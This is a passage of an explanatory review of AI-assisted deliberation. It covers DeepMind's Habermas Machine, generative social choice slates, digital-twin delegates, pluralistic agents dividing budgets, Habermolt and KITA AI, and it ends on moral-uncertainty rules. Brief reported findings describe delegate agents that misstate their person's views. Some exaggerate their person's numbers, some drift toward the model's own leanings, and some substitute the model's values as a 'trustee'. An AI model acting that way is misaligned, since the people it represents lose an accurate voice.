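An earlier version of the system, from 2022, added up predicted scores instead. Its designers could set it to maximise the average score or, under a max-min rule, the score of the most dissatisfied member. Tessler, Evans and colleagues object in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that adding scores assumes we can compare how strongly different people hold their preferences, and that it may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems, but the Schulze method gives a minority no special protection, so any protection has to come from the content of the candidate statements and from the critiques.

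The researchers tested which parts of the system mattered in experiments with 1,692 participants, where some groups used versions with a component missing. According to the 2026 paper, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. The small reward model, trained for this task, also seemed to work better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that was only given instructions.

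The machine's success therefore depends heavily on how well it predicts individuals. If it mispredicts a member's preferences, it casts that person's simulated vote wrongly. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that methods for predicting raters made larger errors about people whose judgments were unusual. If the machine has the same weakness, it would distort dissenters' votes most. The members' real votes and critiques reduce the effect of these errors, but members can vote only on drafts that have won a simulated election. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions made about them so that they can correct mistakes.

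### Compared with human mediators

The study had 5,734 participants, all living in the United Kingdom and mostly recruited through a crowdsourcing site. Of these, 439 took part in the comparison with human mediators. The researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members then compared the mediator's statement with the machine's.

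Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time, and they agreed with the machine's statements more strongly. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but the difference in agreement remained after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length.

This is a modest lead over amateurs, and only in writing a first draft, because the experiment left out the critiques. A professional mediator can ask what someone meant by an odd remark, or notice that two people are using a word differently, but the experiment gave nobody the chance to do so. The machine had a clearer advantage in speed, producing a statement in seconds while the human mediators needed several minutes.

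Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues nevertheless list perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. The closest support they report is that the judges thought the machine's statements less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion.

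In the three main sets of groups, members preferred the statement revised using their critiques over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. People might simply favour a text they have worked on, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but one version of the machine did not receive them. Members ranked the statements based on their critiques higher. This is good evidence that the machine uses people's objections, because members had put in the same effort in either case.

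### Whether groups became less divided

Members rated their position on each question before and after the session, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentage of members who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. If four members of a group of five agree with a proposal and one disagrees, the gap is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points.

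In the three main sets of groups, this figure rose by about 9, 9 and 6 points. It moves by 40 points when one person in a group of five changes sides, so an average rise of 8 points is what would result if one person joined the majority in one of every five groups. In the first set, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A group counts as unanimous even if some members strongly agree and others only somewhat agree, whatever their reasons.

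To test whether people's views had converged merely because they learned what the others thought, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate one another's opinions, with no group statement. Agreement within the groups did not change. Reading other people's views was therefore not enough, but these groups did not talk to one another, so the experiment cannot show that the machine works better than conversation. In the comparison with human mediators, members' views also converged in the rounds where they preferred the human's statement. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that a good joint statement brings people together whether a person or the machine writes it.

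Participants' reports are harder to interpret. After 60.3% of the rounds, they said that their view had not changed, and after 30.1%, that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet after 66.6% of the rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own written opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Some may have chosen it out of politeness. Others may have found that the machine put their view better than they had managed in five minutes, which would be a success in representing them. But people can also prefer a well-written statement that leaves out the point that mattered most to them. The researchers could have checked for this by asking each member beforehand for their most important reason, then looking for it in the final statement.

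### Minorities in the text and in the vote

Tessler and colleagues also measured how far each statement leaned towards the minority in its group. A language model turned every text into a list of numbers, which gives the text a location. The researchers then drew a line from the location of a sentence rejecting the proposal to that of a sentence supporting it, and found where each opinion and each group statement fell along the line. In simplified form, they then looked for the weight $w$ that satisfies

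$$s = w\,m + (1 - w)\,M$$

where $s$ is the position of the group statement, $m$ the average position of the minority's opinions and $M$ that of the majority's. If the majority is at 1 and the minority at −1, a weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 moves it to 0.28.

Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers attribute this increase to the minority objecting to a first statement that appeals to the majority, and the revision addressing those objections.

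This measures direction and captures little about reasons. A statement in favour of votes at 16 could move towards the opponents by adding that some members have doubts, without giving their reasons. The measure of direction is also rough, since the position of a member's written opinion accounted for only 41% of the variation in members' own ratings.

Although the revisions gave the minority more space, opinion drifted towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Groups that only read one another's opinions could also see who was outnumbered, but they did not converge. This counts against the explanation that people gave in because they saw that they were outnumbered. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority also did not shift towards it significantly more than other groups. The content of the statements probably persuaded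 people, though the study doesn't identify which aspect of it did.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen residents meet to discuss a public issue, usually after hearing from experts. Tessler and colleagues ran an online version in April and May 2023 with 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met for three weekly one-hour sessions and covered nine questions. They did not hear from experts or have a phase for gathering facts.

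Groups again became less divided, and on some questions opinion shifted in the same direction across groups.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

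The evidence is strongest for the first two. Views on Brexit did not change at all. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the rise could be due to chance.

A 12-point shift on asylum policy after one short exercise would matter a great deal in a real assembly, so it is important to know whether the machine was pushing people. The researchers checked whether groups moved towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relation. But the estimate did point in that direction, and a study of this size could miss a modest effect. All the groups used the machine, so these figures also cannot separate its influence from the effect of thinking about a question for 15 minutes.

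The assembly's 200 participants worked in small groups and never produced a single statement for all of them. Tessler and colleagues tested the machine only on groups of up to five. They expect newer models to handle hundreds of opinions at once, but they warn in the 2026 paper that optimising a statement for the approval of so many people could produce a short, bland one. It would also be hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included invented ones.

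The 2026 paper therefore suggests working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then merge the statements ten at a time until one was left. People could inspect the result at every stage. But merging in stages can distort the balance of opinion. Suppose nine people sit at three tables of three, and four of them favour a plan. If two of the four sit at one table and two at another, they are the majority at both tables. If the majority prevailed at each stage, the plan would win although five of the nine oppose it.

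The machine cannot check facts, so a group with false beliefs may get a statement that repeats them. It also relies on people to describe their opinions honestly, and someone who used it repeatedly might learn to get a better result by overstating their position. The researchers had removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. In 2026 they still listed as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the outcome had real political consequences.

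Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for deliberation, describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show participants what such a system produces. The closest thing to a practical application in the review is a 2025 experiment in which De and colleagues used a similar tool to improve the notes that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts.

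### Is agreement the right goal?

Habermas himself objected to the machine. He told the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used for promotion, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a post on a political philosophy blog. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service.

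Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, explains the alleged misunderstanding. For Habermas, people who deliberate must be open to reaching agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way. This is a condition for arguing honestly, not a requirement that the argument end in agreement. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and treated disagreement as a possible result of good deliberation. The machine, however, always returns a statement on behalf of the group, and its procedure has no step at which members can conclude that their positions are irreconcilable.

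A second objection is that the machine leaves out the exchange of reasons. In Habermas's theory, people justify their views to one another and may change what they want as a result, but the machine's users write alone, and an algorithm calculates which text they will accept. In the conference paper *AI and Deliberation*, Reber argues that such tools resemble sophisticated surveys more than genuine deliberation. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, makes a similar case in *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM. He argues that people come to understand the values behind a disagreement through friction with one another, and that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether group members came to trust or respect one another. In surveys after the sessions, participants did often report that they had learned about other viewpoints, and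 almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. This is some evidence of understanding, though it rests on people's own impressions.

The political objection is that the machine treats conflict as a problem to remove. Palomo Hernández points out that a language model generated the questions from examples written by the designers, who then filtered the results. One example was whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and he suggests that none was about regulating big technology companies. He concedes that a group could use the machine on its own questions. He also complains that the machine leaves out the organisations that connect a small discussion to wider politics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports a related argument by Oleart and Palomo Hernández that offering technical solutions to democracy's problems depoliticises those problems.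 For example, a dispute between tenants and landlords over rent is partly a conflict of interests, and a statement that both sides can sign may not address the rent.

Alessandro Volpe is more sympathetic. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), he accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive.

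Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the system that Tessler and colleagues tested. Palomo Hernández calls its idea of fairness utilitarian because it adds up everyone's predicted approval. The 2022 version did this, but the tested system counts rankings instead. Whether the machine deserves its name also doesn't affect whether it works. It matters more whether a single statement can represent people who still disagree.

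In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that it can, because common ground is not the same as agreement. They borrow the term from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A group statement could declare shared values, or it could record where the group agrees and disagrees, and so set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. Members might also accept a statement as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they dislike its content. The machine's output is only a proposal, which people can reject.

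This is a reasonable use of the machine, but the experiments mostly tested something narrower. The researchers say the 2024 study produced statements of shared values in the first person plural. They trained the machine on how much people agreed with its statements, which rewards describing a disagreement only when members like to see it described. They also presented members' opinions converging as a benefit, but people can accept a premise for the sake of conversation without changing their opinions. A direct test would ask members to state the other side's main objection before and after the session. If the statement clarified the disagreement, they should do better the second time.

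Zaghouani proposes changing what the machine aims for. Each candidate statement would have to include a line naming the value conflicts that remain. The system would then choose the candidate with the highest value of

$$\alpha E + \beta C + \gamma D - \delta X$$

where $E$ is predicted endorsement, $C$ is how well the statement covers the main clusters of opinion, $D$ is how well it covers minority clusters, and $X$ is a penalty for leaving out important critiques. The group's representatives would agree on limits for the four weights beforehand. To find out whose contribution produced a phrase, the system would remove a contribution, write the statement again and see whether the phrase disappeared. Participants could challenge any phrase that misrepresented them. Zaghouani has specified this design in detail but reports no trial of it with people.

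### Several statements instead of one

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by giving the group several statements. Their method produces a short list, or slate, in which each statement sets out a whole viewpoint and the number of statements for a viewpoint reflects how many people hold it. Readers can see from the slate how the group divides.

The name combines two fields. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of voting, and it normally assumes a fixed list of options. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, for instance, voters could choose only to remain in the European Union or to leave it, even if more people would have supported an arrangement in between. A language model can write options that no one had listed, but then someone has to work out how people would vote on options they have never seen.

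Fish and colleagues therefore use a language model for two kinds of task, which they call queries.

- A *discriminative query* asks how well a given statement would represent a given person. The answer is a number, $u_i(\alpha)$ for person $i$ and statement $\alpha$, which the model predicts from what that person has written.
- A *generative query* asks for a new statement. It specifies a set of people and a number $r$, and asks for the statement whose $r$th-highest score among those people is as high as possible.

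$r$ determines how many people the statement must suit. For 20 people, $r = 20$ gives the statement that is best for the least satisfied person (a max-min rule). With $r = 1$, the statement only has to suit one person perfectly.

Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20. The process searches for the statement whose 20th-highest score among all 100 people is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people with the highest scores for it and removes them from the group. It then repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

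If the language model answers every query perfectly, this process guarantees what Fish and colleagues call *balanced justified representation*. Whenever some statement, written or unwritten, would score at least $\theta$ with every member of a group of at least 20 people, at least one member is assigned a statement that scores $\theta$ or more with that person. A large enough group of like-minded people therefore cannot be ignored altogether.

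The guarantee can be proved by contradiction. If it failed, there would be a group of 20 and a statement that would give each of them at least $\theta$, while their assigned statements all score below $\theta$. At the start of the first round in which the process set aside any member of this group, all 20 were still available, so there was a statement with a 20th-highest score of at least $\theta$. The process picks the statement with the highest possible 20th-highest score, so everyone it set aside in that round got at least $\theta$. That includes a member of the group, which contradicts the assumption.

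Only one of the group's 20 members is guaranteed a good statement, and the other 19 may each get a worse one. Fish and colleagues show that one natural stronger guarantee is sometimes impossible to satisfy. A group of 19 like-minded people has no guarantee. A longer slate would cover smaller minorities, and with ten statements, a group of ten would be large enough.

Even so, the slate represents a divided group very differently from the Habermas Machine. If 60 people out of 100 hold one view and 40 hold another, the 60 can win every election under the Schulze method. On a slate of five statements, three would go to the 60 and two to the 40, assuming that the people on each side agree with each other. A slate also gives people less reason to write vague statements. Fish and colleagues judge how well each person is represented by the one statement assigned to them, because counting partial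 agreement with several statements would favour vague, inoffensive ones.

The researchers tried the process on abortion policy. It produced a slate of five statements from the written opinions of a sample of 100 US residents. The researchers then recruited 100 different people and matched each statement to 20 of them. In this second group, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Since these people had not supplied the opinions behind the statements, the slate appears to describe views common among Americans, not just those of the first 100 participants. But the result depends partly on the matching, because each person only had to feel represented by one statement, not by the whole slate.

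The mathematical guarantee does not automatically apply to a real language model, because real models make mistakes. A model's prompt length is also limited, while a generative query about everyone needs a prompt that grows with the number of participants. Fish and colleagues prove that, in general, no process can avoid such long prompts without using an enormous number of queries. But if people's preferences follow sufficiently simple patterns, random samples of participants are enough for the guarantee to hold with high probability.

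*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) is a follow-up that uses different methods. Its system, PROSE, produced four slates using GPT-4o. GPT-4o had difficulty finding groups of people with matching opinions, so PROSE finds the groups with other techniques, such as clustering texts by similarity, and uses GPT-4o only to write a consensus statement for people who already largely agree. It also considers many candidate statements each time, because single answers could be biased or invented. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may find such groups more reliably.

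PROSE needs a consensus statement for each group of like-minded people, and DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine to write such statements. Seeking agreement is much less objectionable inside a group that mostly shares a view, because the other views have statements of their own. However, a slate of statements doesn't settle the decision. A legislature can learn from it that a fifth of the public wants one abortion law and two-fifths want another, but can still pass only one.

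Both systems also need people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a machine can combine thousands of opinions, but participants in AI-mediated deliberation still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its own system has AI representatives deliberate in their place.

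## AI delegates: agents that speak for individual people

An AI delegate takes part in a discussion on behalf of one person, who does not have to be there. Delegates would spare people the reading and writing that the Habermas Machine requires, but an absent person cannot object when the delegate misstates their view. The delegate therefore has to predict fairly accurately what the person would say.

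### Predicting one person's answers

The best-known test of this is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,052 adults in the United States each talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which asked about their lives and opinions and improvised follow-up questions. The same people then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, and played games for real money in which they could cooperate or keep more for themselves. A language model used each person's transcript to predict their answers and choices. The researchers left out survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

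People do not always agree with themselves, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. This gives a way to scale the agent's accuracy:

$$\text{scaled accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers the agent matches}}{\text{share the person repeats two weeks later}}$$

The first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, became known for an accuracy figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is scaled, so the agents matched far fewer than 85% of people's answers. Scaled accuracy is the number of answers the agent matches divided by the number the person repeats when asked again. If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers and the agent matches 68, the scaled accuracy is 68/80 = 85%. Agents given only a person's demographics scored about 70% on the same scale.

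Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Each scaled figure here is the result divided by 79.5%.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

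Scaling makes weak predictions look good. Giving everyone the most common answer uses no information about the individual, yet it scores 75%. A more informative measure is the share of the gap between demographic predictions and people's own consistency that the interview closes, which is $(69.4 - 60.4)/(79.5 - 60.4) \approx 47\%$, or 65% with the survey answers added. Scores can also exceed 100%. Someone who says yes to a question 80% of the time, at random, will agree with their earlier answer only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, but an agent that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time.

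The interview still adds information about the person, and a small part of the transcript provides much of it. When the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. But the interviews did not help predict what people did in the games. The average error was 0.29 for agents with interviews and survey answers, 0.27 for agents with demographics alone, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. An agent given someone's opinions may therefore still predict poorly how much that person would give up in a negotiation.

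### Weaker results from digital twins

Researchers call a model of a particular person a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset for building such twins, contains more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from it reached an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 when scaled by how consistently people answered the same questions.

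Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from this dataset back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of their digital twins. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so an answer one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Models given only the person's demographics scored 0.746, and models given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

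The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. Across participants, the average correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the twins put the two people in the right order. Getting the order right could be useful to a market researcher, but a delegate has to state its own person's position.

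These results look much worse than Park and colleagues', partly because the tests differ. Peng and colleagues asked about new material, such as whether people would share a particular article, while the General Social Survey asks about settled opinions and facts about people's lives. Newer models may also help, though Peng and colleagues got no better results overall when they switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. In Park and colleagues' study, moving to Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by about four points for agents with interviews and surveys, and by nearly as much for agents with only demographics, so the newer model was hardly any better at using what people had said about themselves and had mostly improved at guessing in general.

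The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so twins acting as delegates would represent these people better than others. The twins were also more favourable to technology than the people they copied. For example, they were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. A group of such delegates might therefore agree to an AI policy that the people they represent would reject.

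### Copying a person or acting for them

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a faithful representative as one that leads the group to the same outcome as the person would have. By this standard, mistakes matter only if they affect the decision, so a delegate could match most of someone's survey answers and still fail by getting the deciding question wrong. This is harder to test than survey accuracy, because someone has to run the discussion with the person in it as well.

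Both standards treat the person's own behaviour as correct. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from political theory between a delegate in the strict sense, who repeats the person's preferences, and a trustee, who judges what would serve the person's interests. A trustee could correct a preference that rests on a false belief, but could also replace the person's values with the model's and present the result as the person's interest.

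### How pluralistic agents deliberate

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that deliberate about AI policy. The agents first wrote rules for swarms of AI agents, on behalf of simulated people invented by a language model. This task proved too easy, as the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity in all 1,000 deliberations, and 916 of the resulting policies included a rule requiring human approval. Anthis and colleagues therefore gave the agents a budget to divide, so that more money for one priority meant less for another.

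On privacy, for example, the four priorities are requiring consent to use people's data, limiting government surveillance, using as little data as possible, and paying people for their data.

1. The agent asks its person how to divide the money, then asks two follow-up questions about their reasons.
2. Five agents discuss the budget in writing, under aliases, and each sends one message per round.
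3. After each round, another model, the Policy Writer, drafts a budget. Its last draft is the group's policy.

The instructions forbid an agent to attribute to the person it represents a view they did not express, or to accept a proposal on their behalf. But if the discussion undermines the person's reason for a position, the agent may argue for what it thinks the person would then want, which makes it partly a trustee.

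To measure influence, Anthis and colleagues compared the final budget with the one each simulated person had wanted beforehand. They scored similarity as 100 minus the total variation distance, which here is the percentage of the money that would have to move to turn one budget into the other. If someone wants a split of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group settles on 25% each, 20% of the money would have to move, so the similarity is 80.

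A group might have chosen an even split without hearing from this person, so a high score alone does not show influence. In one experiment, in which all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models, the final budget had an average similarity of 75.0 to the budget a simulated person wanted, compared with 68.8 for budgets from groups without that person. Having an agent in a group of five thus brought the result about 6.2 points closer to what its person wanted.

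### What the 68% and 82% mean

Anthis and colleagues then recruited people in the United States for a preregistered study, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses in advance. The 746 participants whose data they analysed each went through three processes, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. On average, participants rated their satisfaction 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion in person, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

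The headline result is that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in fairness. Here the gap is the difference between taking part in person and giving input to a single model, and the share recovered is

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{single model}}{\text{in person} - \text{single model}}$$

On a standard satisfaction questionnaire, agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single model and taking part scored 0.38 above it, so agents closed $0.26/0.38 \approx 68\%$ of that 0.38 gap, which is itself fairly small. The percentage does not mean that 68% of people were satisfied, or that having an agent was 68% as good as taking part.

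The 68% is the most favourable of three satisfaction results, which vary with the question the researchers asked. The share was $0.33/0.57 \approx 58\%$ when participants compared the three processes directly, and $0.08/0.20 = 40\%$ when they rated each process while it was under way. On fairness, using an agent did not differ significantly from taking part, but the comparison is uncertain enough that agents could have recovered anything from about 60% of the fairness gap to all of it.

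Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, and these judgments explained almost none of their preference for taking part. Some seem to have wanted to take part themselves. One complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". People may also learn more by arguing for themselves. Participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 points after they took part and 13.9 points after an agent did, though some of this change could be ordinary inconsistency.

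The study measured how people felt about the process, not how well the budget reflected their views. The other four members of every group were invented, even when the participant took part in person, so the study did not test how these agents behave when each one speaks for a real person. When participants were asked to imagine a discussion with other people instead, they split evenly between joining it and sending an agent.

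### Talking more to get more

In the experiments with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the instructions each person gave their agent. Some instructions brought the final budget closer to what the person wanted. The effects below come from the experiment with Gemini models. The first two extend the average effect across the full range tested.

| Change | Gain in similarity |
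|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Cooperativeness of 1 out of 10 instead of 10 | 3.1 points |
| Stating the person's exact percentages | 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 points |

The same pattern appeared in the main experiment, which used models from five companies. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Telling agents to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

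These gains are large compared with the 6.2 points an average agent gains for its person. If the effects of length and cooperativeness are additive, an uncooperative agent writing 100 words at a time would gain its person about 9.5 points, and an agreeable one writing five words at a time would gain about 3. The first person would have roughly three times the influence of the second, although both agents speak once per round.

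Some of this inequality might be justified, since people with more detailed views could reasonably have agents that say more, as Anthis and colleagues suggest. But the experiment assigned wordy agents at random, so the extra influence did not go to people who knew or cared more. Real users would also have a reason to choose aggressive settings, because participants with less cooperative agents were more positive about being represented. One participant whose agent gave way too easily felt it had been "steamrolled". If everyone chose a stubborn, long-winded agent, the advantages might cancel out, but the discussion would be worse for everyone.

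A platform could remove some of the inequality by running every agent on the same model, setting a common word limit and rotating the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues propose speaking budgets, which let each agent speak a fixed number of times at moments it chooses, and small committees that revise one another's proposals, but they have tested neither. Committees could also let a minority view win if its supporters held narrow majorities in the right committees. Merging statements in stages could have the same effect in the Habermas Machine.

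Stubbornness is harder to regulate than length. One solution is to let agents argue but use a formula, instead of the model that reads their arguments, to weigh people's preferences. Each person would see the discussion and submit a final budget, and the formula would combine the budgets. The mean gives everyone equal weight but rewards exaggeration. If four people want 40% for a priority and the fifth wants 60%, the mean is 44%, but the fifth can raise it to 52% by demanding 100%. The median stays at 40% either way. However, the medians for four priorities may not add up to 100%, so someone must choose a rule for adjusting them. When the Policy Writer did the weighing, agents that exaggerated their person's numbers gained no more influence than agents that stated them accurately, and in the main experiment they gained less.

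If people bring their own agents, money could matter as well. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that contests between agents create a new source of inequality between people. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose negotiations with stronger ones. It also lists possible remedies, such as a basic agent for everyone or a credential system that matches agents of similar ability.

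A stronger agent can sometimes benefit the other parties too. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with AI help that they could use or ignore. When players could hand their moves to an AI delegate, groups gained significantly more in total, and even players who didn't use it did better, because the delegate offered trades that suited both sides. Only 19% of participants liked this arrangement best, while 44% preferred an AI that advised them and let them decide. Agents dividing a fixed budget have much less room for deals that benefit everyone.

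### Real users and invented stakeholders

*Habermolt* describes a public website where agents act for real users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes that it can use in any later discussion. It checks the open discussions at intervals the user sets, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. Agents can also propose group statements. Every agent ranks the proposals, and the Schulze method picks the winner. An agent that writes more therefore still has only one ballot, though it may influence how others rank the proposals.

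Giving every agent an equal vote is not enough if the agents' opinions come mostly from the model. On a measure of text similarity with a maximum of 1, opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, while opinions written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison is suggestive at best, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the users interviewed may have been unusual. But if the model fills gaps in its notes with its own default view, that view is counted once for every user whose notes are thin.

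Users can correct their agents, and a weekly email shows them something the agent has recently done in their name. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. The others may have been satisfied with the opinions or may never have checked them. Correcting an agent's notes doesn't change its past opinions, so users with the most active agents have the most to fix.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for policymakers in which the agents do not represent real people. Given a policy question, either a language model or the user supplies a list of stakeholders, each with a demographic profile and a set of values. The agents then debate under formal rules. For instance, an objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it stands if no agent answers it. If the agents fail to agree, the system reports this as a result, with the reasons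 behind each position, and assesses the proposals by several standards, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. *Habermolt*, by contrast, always selects one winning statement, even when its users are deeply divided.

Reporting disagreement is an advantage, but disagreement among invented stakeholders shows only that a model can construct a conflict. Whoever lists the stakeholders determines how many agents are on each side. Agreement among the agents is no more reliable. Anthis and colleagues cite research by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report no comparison with real stakeholders. They warn that their results are not consultations with the population and that experts must interpret them.

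Real users can say when a delegate gets them wrong, which gives researchers something to check it against. They also have a claim to be counted. An invented fisherman can't provide that check and has no such claim, so there is no fact about how much weight his opinion should get. However, the people who sign up for a website like Habermolt are not a representative sample and may not include any fishermen. A ministry planning a new port could use KITA AI to discover that it had forgotten about fishing rights, but it would still have to ask the fishermen what they wanted.

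## An agent with several ethical theories: acting under moral uncertainty

A delegate can ask its user what to argue for, but the user may also be torn. Someone may think that eating pork is probably fine and still take seriously the view that it is a grave wrong. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which is doubt about what matters morally rather than about the facts. An agent in this position has to act before anyone has settled which ethical theory is right, so it needs a rule for weighing the theories, which are the conflicting perspectives in this case.

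### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The simplest rule is to follow the theory that seems most likely to be right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in some form of utilitarianism, on which the right act produces the most well-being, and 10% confident in egoism, on which everyone should pursue their own interests. If the agent divides utilitarianism into ten equally likely versions, each version gets 9%, and egoism becomes the most likely theory. The agent would then do what egoism recommends even when it is 90% sure that this is wrong.

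The rule also ignores how much is at stake. In a case from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her three options is fine if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and another is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way. It seems the sensible choice, although neither view recommends it.

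MacAskill and colleagues propose treating moral doubt like doubt about facts. If Sophie is unsure whether chickens are persons, she has reason not to eat them, and it shouldn't matter whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. Each theory $i$ has a credence $C_i$, the agent's degree of belief in it, and gives every act $a$ a score $W_i(a)$ for how strongly the theory supports the act. The agent chooses the act with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*:

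$$EC(a) = \sum_i C_i\,W_i(a)$$

Suppose an agent has two theories and two possible acts.

| | Theory 1 (credence 0.7) | Theory 2 (credence 0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | −100 | −23 |
| Act B | 8 | 0 | 5.6 |

The agent does B, which is slightly worse under the more likely theory but avoids a disaster under the other. But if we divide theory 2's scores by 100, A scores $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 1 = 6.7$ and B still scores 5.6, so the agent does A. Dividing by any number above about 21 changes the choice from B to A, even though theory 2 still ranks B above A.

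### Why the theories share no unit

A theory's scores rank the acts and give the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The unit is arbitrary, so multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the theory.

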